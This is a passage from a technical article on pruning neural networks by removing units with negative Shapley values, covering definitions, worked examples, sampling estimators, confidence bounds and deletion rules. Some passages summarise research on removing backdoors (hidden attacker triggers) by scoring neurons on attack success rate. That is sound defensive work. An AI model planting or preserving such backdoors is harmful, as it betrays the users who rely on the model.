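# Pruning and repairing neural networks by removing components with negative Shapley values

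## What a Shapley value says about a part of a network, and why it can be negative

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the early 1950s. It is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. The rule requires knowing what every possible subgroup would have earned by itself. Each member is credited with the change in the group's earnings when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the group could have formed.

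Researchers have applied the rule to trained neural networks. The members are parts of the network, and the earnings are a score, such as the share of test questions the network answers correctly. Most parts get a value near zero or above it. A few get a negative value, which means that the network scores worse with the part than without it, on average over many combinations of the other parts. Several groups have tried deleting such parts to shrink networks, improve accuracy in particular languages, reduce bias and disable backdoors (hidden triggers planted by an attacker). How strongly a negative value justifies deleting a part depends on what goes into the average.

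### Units, and how to switch them off

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's numbers. In the simplest design, a layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Convolutional networks, which mostly handle images, instead have channels (or filters), each of which scans the whole image for one feature and produces one output map. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have several attention heads per layer, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. Here, "unit" means a neuron, channel or attention head, or a whole layer when a method removes whole layers.

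Pruning a network means deleting some of it after training. Deleting single weights leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrices, and Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020) point out in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* that ordinary hardware gains little speed from this. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons or attention heads. Removing a neuron also removes its incoming weights and every weight in the next layer that multiplied its output, so the matrices shrink. It also keeps the number of candidates manageable, since a model with millions of weights may have only a hundred or so attention heads.

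Before deleting a unit permanently, researchers ablate it, meaning they switch it off without retraining and look at the effect. The crude way is to set its output to zero. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, multiply each attention head's output by a gate of 1 or 0. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) also zeroes heads, one at a time.

In *Neuron Shapley*, a 2020 paper on image networks, Ghorbani and Zou remove a channel by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. They do this because the later layers have adapted to a typical level of signal. Setting the channel to zero (zero ablation) removes its information and also shifts that level, whereas fixing it at its average (mean ablation) removes only the information. For example, a channel that outputs 5 for every image carries no information, so mean ablation leaves the network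 unchanged. Zero ablation takes 5 away from the signal that later layers receive, which could do real damage. Deleting the channel has the same effect as zero ablation, unless the engineer adds the missing average back as a constant in the next layer. The choice between the two methods can change which units appear harmful.

### The definition

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units in the network. A coalition $S$ is the set of units left on in one evaluation. The characteristic function $v$ gives each coalition a score, which is the network's result on a fixed set of examples (the scoring set) with every unit outside $S$ switched off. The weights stay the same throughout. Ghorbani and Zou rule out even a short retraining for each coalition because it would take too much computation. Held and Yang subtract the score of the network with every head off, so that $v(\emptyset)=0$ for the empty coalition.

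The marginal contribution of unit $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. The Shapley value averages these differences. In its permutation form,

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders of the units and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. In practical terms: start with everything off, switch the units on one by one in some order, and note how much the score moves when $i$ comes on. Then do the same for every other order and take the mean.

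Many orders put the same set of units ahead of $i$. Grouping those orders together gives the subset form:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the units before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it.

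The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, $1/n$. In a layer of 100 units, a unit's effect when only three others are on therefore counts as much as its effect when 97 others are on. A network with so few units on usually performs badly, and nobody plans to use it. But a unit can get a negative value because it makes such networks worse, even if it helps the full network. A negative value is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a unit harms the full network.

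Shapley values are also difficult to compute exactly, because all $2^n$ coalitions need a score. Ancona and colleagues consider this unfeasible beyond 15 to 20 units, so for larger sets researchers estimate the values from a sample of orders.

### Three units, worked through

Take a network with three units, A, B and C, and measure its score in percentage points above the score with everything off. Alone, A scores 30, B scores 20 and C scores 0. The pairs score 40 (A and B), 24 (A and C) and 22 (B and C). All three together score 34. There are six orders:

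| Order of switching on | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 10 | −6 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 10 | −6 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 20 | −6 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 22 | 0 |
| Average | 21.33 | 15.33 | −2.67 |

The subset form gives the same figure for C. The empty coalition and the coalition of A and B each have weight 1/3, and A alone and B alone each have weight 1/6, so the sum is (1/3)(0) + (1/6)(−6) + (1/6)(2) + (1/3)(−6) = −2.67.

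The negative sign correctly predicts that removing C helps, since the score rises from 34 to 40. But the value of −2.67 is a poor estimate of the 6-point gain, because it also averages in C's effect in coalitions where A or B is off, and these don't matter when both are on.

C has a negative Shapley value even though it does no harm alone and helps B a little. Another way to compute the same values shows why. It assigns each group of units the part of its score that its smaller subgroups do not account for, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend. A has a dividend of 30, B has 20 and C has 0. The pair A and B has −10, since together they reach 40 instead of 50. A and C have −6, B and C have +2, and the trio has −2. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the units in the group, so C gets 0 − 3 + 1 − 0.67 = −2.67, as before.

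So most of C's negative value is its half of a clash with A. The other half is subtracted from A's value, where it is small next to the 30 points that A adds by itself. The rule splits the clash equally, regardless of which of the two is at fault. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), which ranks attention heads, stops this sum at pairs to save computation, which would give C a value of −2.

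### Four properties, and what networks do to them

Many rules could divide 34 points among three units. The usual argument for Shapley's is that it alone satisfies four conditions, which Ancona and colleagues restate for the units of a network:

- **Null player.** A unit that never changes the score, whichever other units are on, gets zero. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero is an example.
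- **Symmetry.** Two units that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value. Two exact copies of one channel share the credit equally.
- **Linearity.** If the score is a weighted sum of two scores, each unit's value is the same weighted sum of its two values.
- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the score of the full network minus the score with everything off.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms from Shapley's work, the first of which covers both efficiency and the null player. The table above illustrates efficiency, since each of its six rows goes from the empty network to the full one and therefore adds up to 34, so the averages do too. Linearity would help in a case Ghorbani and Zou imagine, where several hospitals run the same model but may not share patient data. Each hospital could compute the values on its own patients, and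 adding the results would give the values for the combined score.

Pruning by this rule predates the large experiments. Leon (2014) removed elements of very small networks in *Optimizing neural network topology using Shapley value*, fine-tuning what remained after each round. Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018) pruned a 40-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*. By retraining between rounds, they cut it to between seven and nine neurons on average with accuracy above 90%. However, down to about twelve neurons, almost any method of choosing which neurons to remove, including random choice, did about as well.

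Stier and colleagues also concluded that symmetry, efficiency and additivity do not carry over to networks in a straightforward way, because Shapley proved his result for superadditive games. In such games, two separate groups always earn at least as much together as the sum of what they earn apart. Accuracy breaks that condition, since two halves of a network that each score 60% cannot score 120% together.

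That seems too pessimistic. The properties follow from the formula whatever the score is, as the row sums show for efficiency. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the value of any given game when applied to the family of games built from its subgames. A network does lose the guarantee that no part has a negative value. In a superadditive game with no negative scores, a player adds at least its own score to any group it joins, so no value is negative. With accuracy as the score, a smaller network can beat a larger one, as Stier and colleagues note, and some marginal contributions must then be negative.

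*Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (Stier, 2024) derives that a unit's Shapley value cannot fall below $-(n-1)/n$ in a network of $n$ units when scores run from 0 to 1. If the empty network scores 0, this bound holds because a unit cannot lower the score when it is switched on first, which happens in one of every $n$ orders, and can lower it by at most 1 in the other orders. Values in real networks stay far above this bound. Stier reports that most are close to zero or positive when the score is accuracy. He conjectures, without proof, that the average score tends to rise as more units are switched on, even though particular additions lower it. If he is right, clearly harmful units should be a minority in a trained network.

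### Why older importance scores cannot show harm

Engineers ranked units for pruning long before anyone used game theory to do it, and most of the scores they ranked by cannot be negative. Ancona and colleagues compare four of these scores.

The first adds up the absolute sizes of a unit's weights, on the theory that small weights have small effects. The second counts how often a ReLU unit puts out zero on a dataset and treats a mostly silent unit as dispensable. The third, sensitivity, takes the average size of the gradient, meaning how steeply the network's loss (its error measure) changes when the unit's output changes a little. The fourth multiplies that gradient by the output itself:

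$$R_i=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left|\frac{1}{M}\,\frac{\partial L(x;y)}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} z_i\right|,$$

where $z_i$ is the unit's output, with $M$ components, $L$ is the loss and $D$ is the dataset. This is the Taylor score. Without the vertical bars and the averaging factor $1/M$, the product would be a straight-line estimate of how far the loss would fall if one set the unit to zero, and a positive result would mark a harmful unit. The bars throw that information away.

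Held and Yang make the same complaint about the gradient scores that earlier researchers had used on attention heads. The loss reacts strongly to removing either a very useful head or a very harmful one, so both rank at the top and survive pruning. *Shapley Pruning* (2024) objects instead that weight size and gradient sensitivity measure each neuron in isolation. Unsigned scores are still used. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* measures a head's contribution by the average length of its output vector, then separately zeroes the head to find its causal effect.

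Ancona and colleagues built a network small enough to check all this by hand. It computes the larger of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn at random between 0 and 10. Two of its neurons carry half the difference between the numbers, one when $x_1$ is larger and the other when $x_2$ is. A third carries half their sum. The fourth is dead, since its outgoing weight is zero. Weight size and the count of zeros both give the dead neuron some importance, because neither depends on anything after the layer. The two gradient scores are zero even for the three working neurons, because the network is right on every input and so the slope of its squared error is zero everywhere. The Shapley values are 6.25 for each difference neuron, 37.5 for the sum neuron and 0 for the dead one. They add up to 50, the average squared error with all four neurons off.

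Nothing in that network does harm, so it cannot test whether negative Shapley values identify harmful parts. To test this, Ancona and colleagues used untrained networks with random weights and two hidden layers of 2,048 units each. They computed Shapley values on 10,000 training images, then deleted every unit whose average value was negative, without changing the remaining weights. They repeated this with five random initializations. Test accuracy began at about 10%, which is chance. The best pruned networks reached 50.01% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 23.25% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

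The result is striking for a procedure that only deletes units, but these are the best runs. A random network is also bound to contain many units that push towards the wrong answer, so the experiment gives little idea of how many such units remain after training. It does show that the sign of a Shapley value can carry usable information. An unsigned score gives no natural point at which to stop deleting.

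### The cheaper signed score

The leave-one-out effect is much simpler than the Shapley value and can also be negative. It is the score of the full network minus its score with one unit ablated. In the three-unit example it is 12 for A, 10 for B and −6 for C. Computing it for all $n$ units takes only $n+1$ evaluations. The idea goes back at least to Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* of 1989. As Stier and colleagues describe it, that paper rated a component by the training error with and without it. For someone who intends to delete exactly one unit, leave-one-out is the right quantity because it measures the effect of that deletion directly, and averaging over coalitions cannot improve on it.

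Leave-one-out measures a component's effect only in the full coalition, where every other component is present, so it can mislead when more than one is deleted. Suppose two channels are copies of each other and either one is enough to gain 30 points. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but deleting both loses all 30. Their Shapley values are 15 each. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the reverse case, in which a group earns 1 when complete and nothing otherwise. Removing any one member loses the full 1, so the individual effects add up to more than the total to be shared.

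Ghorbani and Zou describe a pair of neurons where the network does better with both or neither than with only one. For example, it might score 30 points with both or neither and 20 with just one. Leave-one-out scoring gives each neuron +10, so pruning by that score would keep both. Each neuron's Shapley value is zero, which fits, since deleting both loses no points. But the zeros don't show that deleting only one loses 10 points. No method that gives each neuron a single number can represent this dependence.

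### Harmful to what?

Every Shapley value described so far depends on a score and a set of examples. Ghorbani and Zou treat the score as a black box, so it can be overall accuracy, accuracy on one class of images, or the gap in performance between groups of people. A different score gives different values, even when the network's weights stay the same. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* uses an entropy score, which measures how much the position a head attends to varies across 500 mathematics problems. This score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so a head at the bottom of the ranking may not be causing any errors.

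A part's Shapley value depends on the examples used to compute it as much as on the score. Held and Yang fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, on English and computed the values of its 144 attention heads separately for 15 languages. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, and the sentences were translations of each other, so only the language differed. The rankings of the heads agreed closely for every language except Swahili. The fifth head in layer six had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. Swahili also had the least text in the model's original training data, and Held and Yang leave open whether the language itself or the shortage of data explains the difference.

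By linearity, the value of that head on an even mixture of the 15 languages is the average of its 15 separate values. Since 14 of them are strongly negative, the average is very likely negative too, and pruning based on the mixture would then remove the head even though it helps with one language. Ancona and colleagues found the same pattern for single images, where a unit can have a large positive value on some inputs and a large negative one on others. They suggest this is one reason rankings by absolute value have often beaten signed rankings in practice, because averaging signed values can rank a unit last even when a sizeable part of the data depends on it.

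## Estimating the values and deciding what to remove

The 144 attention heads in Held and Yang's model form about $2\times10^{43}$ coalitions, far too many to score. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample of orders, then use a rule to decide from the estimates which units to delete, and both steps can introduce errors.

### Sampling orders

The estimate follows from the permutation form of the definition. Programs usually start with the full network and switch units off, which gives the same differences in reverse:

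1. Score the full network on the scoring set.
2. Shuffle the units into a random order.
3. Switch off the first unit and score the network again. The drop in score is one sample of that unit's marginal contribution, and a rise counts as a negative sample.
4. Leave that unit off, switch off the next one, and record the next change. Continue to the end of the order.
5. Shuffle again, repeat, and average each unit's samples.

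Averaging over $T$ random orders instead of all $n!$ introduces no systematic error. The random error shrinks with the square root of $T$, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Each order takes about $n$ evaluations and gives one sample for every unit.

Ancona and colleagues run this procedure on one layer at a time. Switching off a unit doesn't affect earlier layers, so each evaluation can start just after the layer being tested. With five samples per unit and 100 images, the procedure took between 4 and 22 seconds per layer on one graphics card for VGG16, a convolutional image network that had 15 million parameters in this test. Working by layer also changes the meaning of the values. Units in the other layers stay on throughout, so if the tested unit interacts badly with one of them, its value includes all of the resulting harm, whereas Shapley values calculated over the whole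 network would split that harm between the two units.

Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, also work by layer, with five to ten random orders. They compare this with a method based on regression, which looks for the values whose sums come closest to the coalitions' scores:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S}k(S)\Big[v(S)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big]^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

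With these weights, and a very large weight on the full network, fitting all the coalitions recovers the Shapley values. In practice, Adamczewski and colleagues fit 1,000 to 5,000 sampled coalitions, and they report that the regression is somewhat numerically unstable. Each evaluation provides information about every unit, which helps when evaluating even one complete order takes too much computation.

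### Stopping an order early

Much of the computation in step 4 goes into scoring networks that have stopped functioning. Ghorbani and Zou therefore set a performance threshold below which they consider the network nonfunctional. Once the score falls below it, they count the effects of all remaining units in that order as zero. This truncation reduces the computation by a factor of nearly ten.

Held and Yang instead stop when fewer than half of the heads remain, so they don't have to choose a threshold for each dataset. They do this partly to save time, but they also want the estimates to reflect what a head does when most of the network is present.

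*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) describes a third version, which scores the model by its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which it gives the answer the attacker wants. The units to remove are therefore those with the largest positive values. The method stops removing units in a given order when this rate drops below a threshold such as 0.2. It discards the effects it hasn't measured instead of counting them as zero, because a few unlucky orders could otherwise make an important neuron look unimportant.

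Suppose a unit lowers accuracy by 0.02 in any working network and has no effect in a failed one, and the network fails once a tenth of its units are off. The unit's Shapley value is then −0.002. In 50 random removal orders, the unit is removed while the network still works in about five, but by chance it could be two or eight. Counting the other orders as zero gives an estimate of −0.0008 with two and −0.0032 with eight. Discarding them gives −0.02 in both cases, which is ten times the Shapley value but exactly matches the 0.02 gain in accuracy from deleting the unit from the full network.

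Truncation can change what the procedure estimates. The textbook value gives each coalition size the same weight, 1/144 for a model with 144 heads. If Held and Yang's method discards the unmeasured half, each of the 72 larger sizes gets a weight of 1/72 and the smaller sizes get a weight of zero. Counting the unmeasured half as zero instead would halve every value on average, without changing their signs or ranking. Ghorbani and Zou's version stays close to the textbook value as long as effects in dead networks are negligible.

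Giving more weight to nearly complete networks mostly helps someone planning a deletion. In the three-unit network described earlier, adding unit C changed the score by 0 with nothing else on, by −2 on average with one other unit on, and by −6 with both on. The average of all three is −2.67. Without the first it is −4, which is closer to the 6 points that deleting C gains. However, someone who plans to delete five of 144 heads cares about coalitions with at least 139 other heads on, and these still get only 5/72, or 7%, of the weight under Held and Yang's rule.

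Held and Yang have some evidence that their version ranks heads better than plain sampling does. They measured accuracy as they removed heads one by one, following different rankings. Accuracy was 1.6 percentage points higher on average with their ranking than with the one from plain sampling, and 15.1 points higher at 44% of the model's capacity. The test doesn't isolate the effect of truncation, though, because their program also chose which heads to sample more often.

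### Choosing which units to sample

Plain sampling samples every unit equally, even those whose status is already clear. Ghorbani and Zou instead treat the choice of which channel to sample next as a multi-armed bandit problem. Their program keeps a running average of each channel's Shapley value, along with a lower and an upper bound. It keeps sampling a channel only while the 100th largest value lies between that channel's bounds, with a tolerance of 0.0001. When no such channels are left, it has separated the top 100 from the rest.

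That boundary suits a search for the most useful channels. Held and Yang are looking for harmful heads, so they set the boundary at zero and stop sampling a head once the lower bound on its Shapley value is positive. This saves little sampling on heads that have almost no effect, because it takes many samples for their bounds to exclude zero.

Guan and colleagues use a simpler scheme, called $\varepsilon$-greedy sampling, that doesn't need bounds. After a period of random orders, the program splits the neurons into a leading group, with the highest estimates, and the rest. It then builds each new order one neuron at a time, picking from the leading group with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from the rest with probability $\varepsilon$. Neurons in the leading group tend to be switched off first, while the attack still works, so the program collects more usable samples for them. However, the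 orders are no longer uniformly random, and the program often measures one leading neuron when several others are already off. The estimates therefore differ from the textbook Shapley value in another way, though this can help to expose neurons that duplicate each other's damage.

### How many samples a negative value needs

Held and Yang take their confidence bounds from *Empirical Bernstein Stopping* (2008) by Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert. Suppose a head has $t$ independent samples, with average $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and let $\mu$ be the true mean. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

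$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le\sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t},$$

where $R$ is the range of the samples, meaning the distance between the smallest and largest values they could take. Adding the right-hand side to the average gives the upper bound. Held and Yang's rule is to remove a head only if its upper bound is below zero.

They set $R=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, which makes the second term about $10.2/t$, since $\ln 30$ is about 3.40. For a head with an average effect of −0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, the upper bound would not drop below zero until about 1,020 samples, even if every sample were exactly −0.01 and the first term vanished. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it takes about 1,200 samples. A head with an average effect of −0.001 needs at least 10,200.

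The choice of $R$ is questionable. Held and Yang justify it by saying that the model's worst possible performance is zero. Although accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the samples are changes in accuracy, which could in principle lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. A smaller range may well hold in practice, since few heads could change accuracy that much while most of the network is on, but the guarantee depends on assuming it.

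Testing 144 heads at once weakens the guarantee further. Held and Yang treat each side of the interval as a 95% bound. With a 5% error rate, about seven of the 144 heads could look harmful even if all their true values were zero. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, show that dividing $\delta$ by the number of quantities makes a bound of this kind hold for all of them simultaneously. For 144 heads, this raises $\ln(3/\delta)$ from 3.40 to 8.37. The table gives the samples per head needed to confirm an average effect of −0.01.

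| Guarantee covers | Range $R$ | Standard deviation 0 | Standard deviation 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 1 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| One head | 2 | 2,040 | 2,290 |
| All 144 heads | 1 | 2,510 | 2,960 |
| All 144 heads | 2 | 5,020 | 5,640 |

The formula holds for a number of samples fixed in advance, and checking the bounds after every sample gives them more chances to be wrong. When comparing $M$ options over up to $N$ rounds, Mnih and colleagues therefore give each interval an error probability of only $\delta/(MN)$. With 144 heads, 5,100 rounds and $R=1$, this requires about 5,070 samples even at zero variance. Held and Yang's procedure needs this correction less, because stopping early on a head by mistake means keeping a harmful head rather than deleting a useful one. If they fix the number of orders beforehand and check the upper bounds once at the end, they only need to correct for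 the 144 heads to control wrongful deletions.

In practice these bounds are very conservative. With 1,200 samples and a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of the average is about 0.0006, so an effect of −0.01 is 17 standard errors below zero. Under the usual normal approximation, about 11 samples would be enough to conclude that the effect is negative, or 46 with the correction for 144 heads.

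The extra caution protects against rare, large effects. A head might lower accuracy by 0.01 in 98% of coalitions and raise it by 0.6 in the other 2%, perhaps because it takes over when some other head is off. Its true average effect would be positive, at 0.0022. But 11 samples would have an 80% chance of missing all the rare cases, and every sample would then be −0.01, with no variation to suggest that the estimate was wrong. A thousand samples would almost certainly include some of the rare cases. Backup relationships like this are common enough in the examples that motivate Shapley values that it would be unwise to assume they are absent.

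Sampling more orders cannot fix errors that come from the scoring set. Held and Yang score each coalition on 512 examples, so an effect of −0.01 amounts to about five examples. The bound covers only the error from sampling orders, with those 512 examples held fixed. A head's value can be certainly negative on those examples but positive on another 512.

### Accuracy and cost of the estimates

Ghorbani and Zou checked their bandit method against plain sampling on SqueezeNet, a small image network with 2,976 channels. Plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per channel, while the bandit method needed fewer than 10,000 for most channels. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988 and an $R^2$ (the share of variance in one set of values that the other accounts for) of 0.975.

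This is impressive for a tenth of the samples, especially as the bandit method aims only to identify the top 100. But a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee the right sign for values near zero. If 0.988 is Spearman's rank correlation, the root-mean-square difference between a channel's two ranks is about 133 places out of 2,976. Shifts of that size may matter little when a few channels have far higher values than the rest, but they matter more for a rule that deletes every channel with a negative value, because so many values are close to zero.

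Guan and colleagues compared their $\varepsilon$-greedy sampling with Ghorbani and Zou's bandit method, using only 50 orders for each. As a reference, they ran plain sampling with 5,000 orders. Of each method's top 50 neurons, 46 from $\varepsilon$-greedy sampling and 27 from the bandit method were among the reference's top 70. Guan and colleagues attribute the bandit method's lower count to its Bernstein bound, which they consider too conservative.

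The arithmetic supports them, because with $R=1$ and $\delta=0.1$ the uncertainty after 50 samples is still at least 0.2 in either direction, so the bounds can separate hardly any neurons. The comparison is therefore good evidence about which method to use when there is time for only 50 orders, but it doesn't test the bandit method under the conditions it was built for. With ten orders, the upper end of what Adamczewski and colleagues use, the uncertainty would exceed 1, the full range of accuracy. So few orders give a ranking, but no usable guarantee about whether any neuron's value is positive or negative.

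The amount of computation varies just as widely. Guan and colleagues evaluated 50 orders in about ten minutes on one graphics card for a network that classifies traffic signs. Held and Yang put their computation at $3.27\times10^{16}$ floating-point operations, compared with $3.33\times10^{14}$ for a gradient score, and report that accurate estimates took several days on one graphics card. They consider this reasonable for studying a model in depth but too slow for rapid experiments.

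That is a ratio of about 98, which looks low given the sample sizes above. A gradient score needs one forward and one backward pass over its examples, roughly the work of three forward passes. On the same examples, 98 times that work would allow about 300 evaluations, or two per head, but the bound requires a thousand samples per head to confirm a one-point effect. Either the gradient score used many more examples, or Held and Yang took far fewer samples than the bound requires, or the operation counts are wrong. The running time of several days may be a better guide for anyone planning to repeat the work.

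### Rules for deleting

The simplest rule is to delete every unit with a negative estimate, as Ancona and colleagues did with their untrained networks. This rule needs no extra settings, but it treats estimates of −0.0001 and −0.05 alike. When a unit does almost nothing, sampling noise determines the sign of its estimate and therefore whether it is deleted. Deleting one such unit by mistake does little harm, but a network may have hundreds of them, and some may be backups for each other.

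Requiring the upper bound to be below zero deals with this noise but takes many more samples. Held and Yang may not have applied this rule throughout. They state it when describing their method, but the captions to their results describe removing every head with a value below zero. The two rules remove the same heads only if every head with a negative estimate also has an upper bound below zero.

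An engineer who needs a network of a certain size will usually delete the $K$ units with the lowest values instead, regardless of sign. If fewer than $K$ units have negative values, this also removes units with positive values, starting with the smallest.

Adamczewski and colleagues tested how well such rankings identify which units to remove. They used a 10-channel and a 20-channel layer of a reduced LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. For each number of deletions from one to five, they found the least damaging set of channels to remove and measured its overlap with the lowest-ranked channels in each ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In the 10-channel layer, exact Shapley values scored 0.944, values from sampled orders 0.918 and leave-one-out effects 0.916. In the 20-channel layer, sampled values scored 0.372 and leave-one-out effects 0.33.

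They correctly conclude that leave-one-out works well for small layers but deteriorates badly in larger ones. However, the sampled Shapley values deteriorated almost as much, and the regression estimates did no better than leave-one-out. Even the best possible ranking scored only 0.74 in the larger layer. No ranking can always match the best sets, because the best pair to delete may not include the best single unit. For example, if channel 5 is the best single deletion but channels 2 and 7 are the best pair, a ranking must put 5 first to get the single deletion right, so its first two channels can't be 2 and 7.

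Ancona and colleagues compute each unit's value separately for every example, then rank units by the mean plus twice the standard deviation across examples. The added term protects units that part of the data depends on, which a plain average can rank last. A unit with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.9 and is safe from removal. One with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.03 scores −0.04, because it does harm on nearly all examples. They found that this ranking gave significantly better results than the plain mean and used it in all their later pruning experiments.

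The rule resembles Held and Yang's upper bound, but that bound approaches the mean as samples accumulate, while the spread across examples is a property of the unit and doesn't shrink with more sampling. The rule also protects some units that should be removed. Suppose a unit has no effect on 95% of inputs and an effect of −1 on the other 5%. Its mean is −0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.22, so it scores about 0.39 and ranks as fairly important, although it never helps on any input. A rule based on how much a unit helps on the inputs where it does help would avoid this mistake.

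### When a negative value gives the wrong answer

Suppose there were no sampling error at all. A negative value could still belong to a unit that the network needs. Take three units again, with scores of 0 for the empty network, 30 for A alone, 20 for B alone and 0 for C alone. A and B together score 40, A and C score 15, B and C score 5, and all three score 42. C's marginal contributions are:

| Already on | Score without C | Score with C | C adds | Weight |
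|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A | 30 | 15 | −15 | 1/6 |
| B | 20 | 5 | −15 | 1/6 |
| A and B | 40 | 42 | +2 | 1/3 |

C's Shapley value is −4.33, yet removing C from the full network lowers performance by 2 points. C disturbs A or B when only one of them is on, but A and B together compensate for the disturbance. The Shapley value counts the cases where only one is on, although only the last row describes a network that anyone would use.

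A confidence bound can't help here, because −4.33 is the exact value and more samples would only bring the estimate closer to it. Truncation helps if it drops enough rows. Dropping only the first row worsens the average to −6.5. Keeping only the last row gives the right answer, +2, but that is just the leave-one-out effect.

In other cases, leave-one-out fails instead. Suppose units D and E each lower the score by 10 points, and having both on lowers it no further. Removing only one changes nothing, because the other still lowers the score, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Whichever of the two is switched on first in an order gets −10 and the other gets 0, so each has a Shapley value of −5. Removing both raises the score by 10 points. Only the negative Shapley values indicate that these units are harmful, and a search that relied on single deletions would miss them.

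These two cases suggest using Shapley values to list candidates for removal and then testing the deletions. The test should remove the exact set of units the engineer plans to delete from the full network, because results for individual units can make a deletion look better or worse than it is. Testing a short list takes little compute. Six candidates have 64 possible subsets, and scoring all of them takes less compute than evaluating one complete ordering of 144 heads.

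The test also needs examples that were not used to compute the values. Among 144 heads, some will look harmful on a given set of examples by chance, and a deletion rule will select those heads. Testing on the same examples would therefore overstate the gain. Ghorbani and Zou split the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves, one for computing values and one for testing. Ancona and colleagues set aside 100 examples from the test set for computing values and test on the rest. If an engineer uses held-out data to choose the best of 64 subsets, the chosen subset may look best partly by chance, so an unbiased estimate of the gain requires a third set of examples.

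Deleting a unit changes the values of the units that remain, which is the argument for re-estimating after each removal. Suppose a network scores 36 with units F and G both on, 40 with either one alone and 38 with neither. Both have a Shapley value of −1, so a rule that deletes all negative units removes both and ends at 38. But once F is gone, G's effect is +2, so re-estimating would show that G should stay, keeping the score at 40. Re-estimating can also reveal damage, as it does with D and E. After D is deleted, E's leave-one-out effect is −10, but the engineer has to accept that deleting D brings no immediate gain.

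Re-estimating every value after each removal multiplies the computing time by the number of removals, which could turn days into weeks for Held and Yang's method. Someone who prunes one layer at a time, as Ancona and colleagues do, can get part of the benefit with no extra computation by estimating each layer's values on the network as pruned so far. If there are only a few candidates for removal, a faster option is to recompute only their leave-one-out effects after each deletion, which takes one evaluation per candidate, and to run the full estimate again only when those effects have changed a lot.

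## Pruning channels, neurons and layers to make a network smaller

Engineers usually prune a network to save memory and computing time, and they accept a small loss of accuracy in return. A unit can then be worth deleting because it matters less than the others, even if it isn't harmful. Compression experiments therefore mostly test whether Shapley values rank units well, and they give only indirect evidence about whether deleting a unit can improve a network.

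### Four requirements for a pruning score

Ancona and colleagues start from the four-neuron network described earlier, which computes the larger of two numbers. Because they understood that network completely, they could say in advance what a good score should report about it:

- The dead neuron should come out as safe to delete.
- The two neurons that carry half the difference between the numbers should get equal values, since they do the same job on opposite halves of the inputs.
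- All three working neurons should get values other than zero.
- Each difference neuron should get less than the neuron that carries half the sum, because the network still answers correctly on half of the inputs without it.

Of the five scores compared, only the Shapley value meets every requirement. The other four fail in the ways described earlier, and the sum of weight sizes also gives the two difference neurons unequal values.

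This is a fair argument against the four older scores, but it doesn't show that a score has to average over coalitions. The comparison omits the leave-one-out effect, which also meets all four requirements. By hand calculation, deleting either difference neuron raises the average squared error by 2.08, deleting the sum neuron raises it by 29.17, and deleting the dead neuron changes nothing. These effects add up to about 33 instead of 50, but none of the four requirements concerns the total. Any advantage of the Shapley value over leave-one-out has to come from larger networks, where units can compensate for each other's removal.

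### Pruning VGG16 without retraining

The main experiments use VGG16, the image network from the timing test above. The version trained on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 93.3%. Ancona and colleagues took one layer at a time, deleted its filters one by one from the lowest-ranked upwards, and recorded the test loss after each deletion. They treated each layer separately, with the rest of the network intact. To compare rankings across the whole network, they computed the area under the loss curves:

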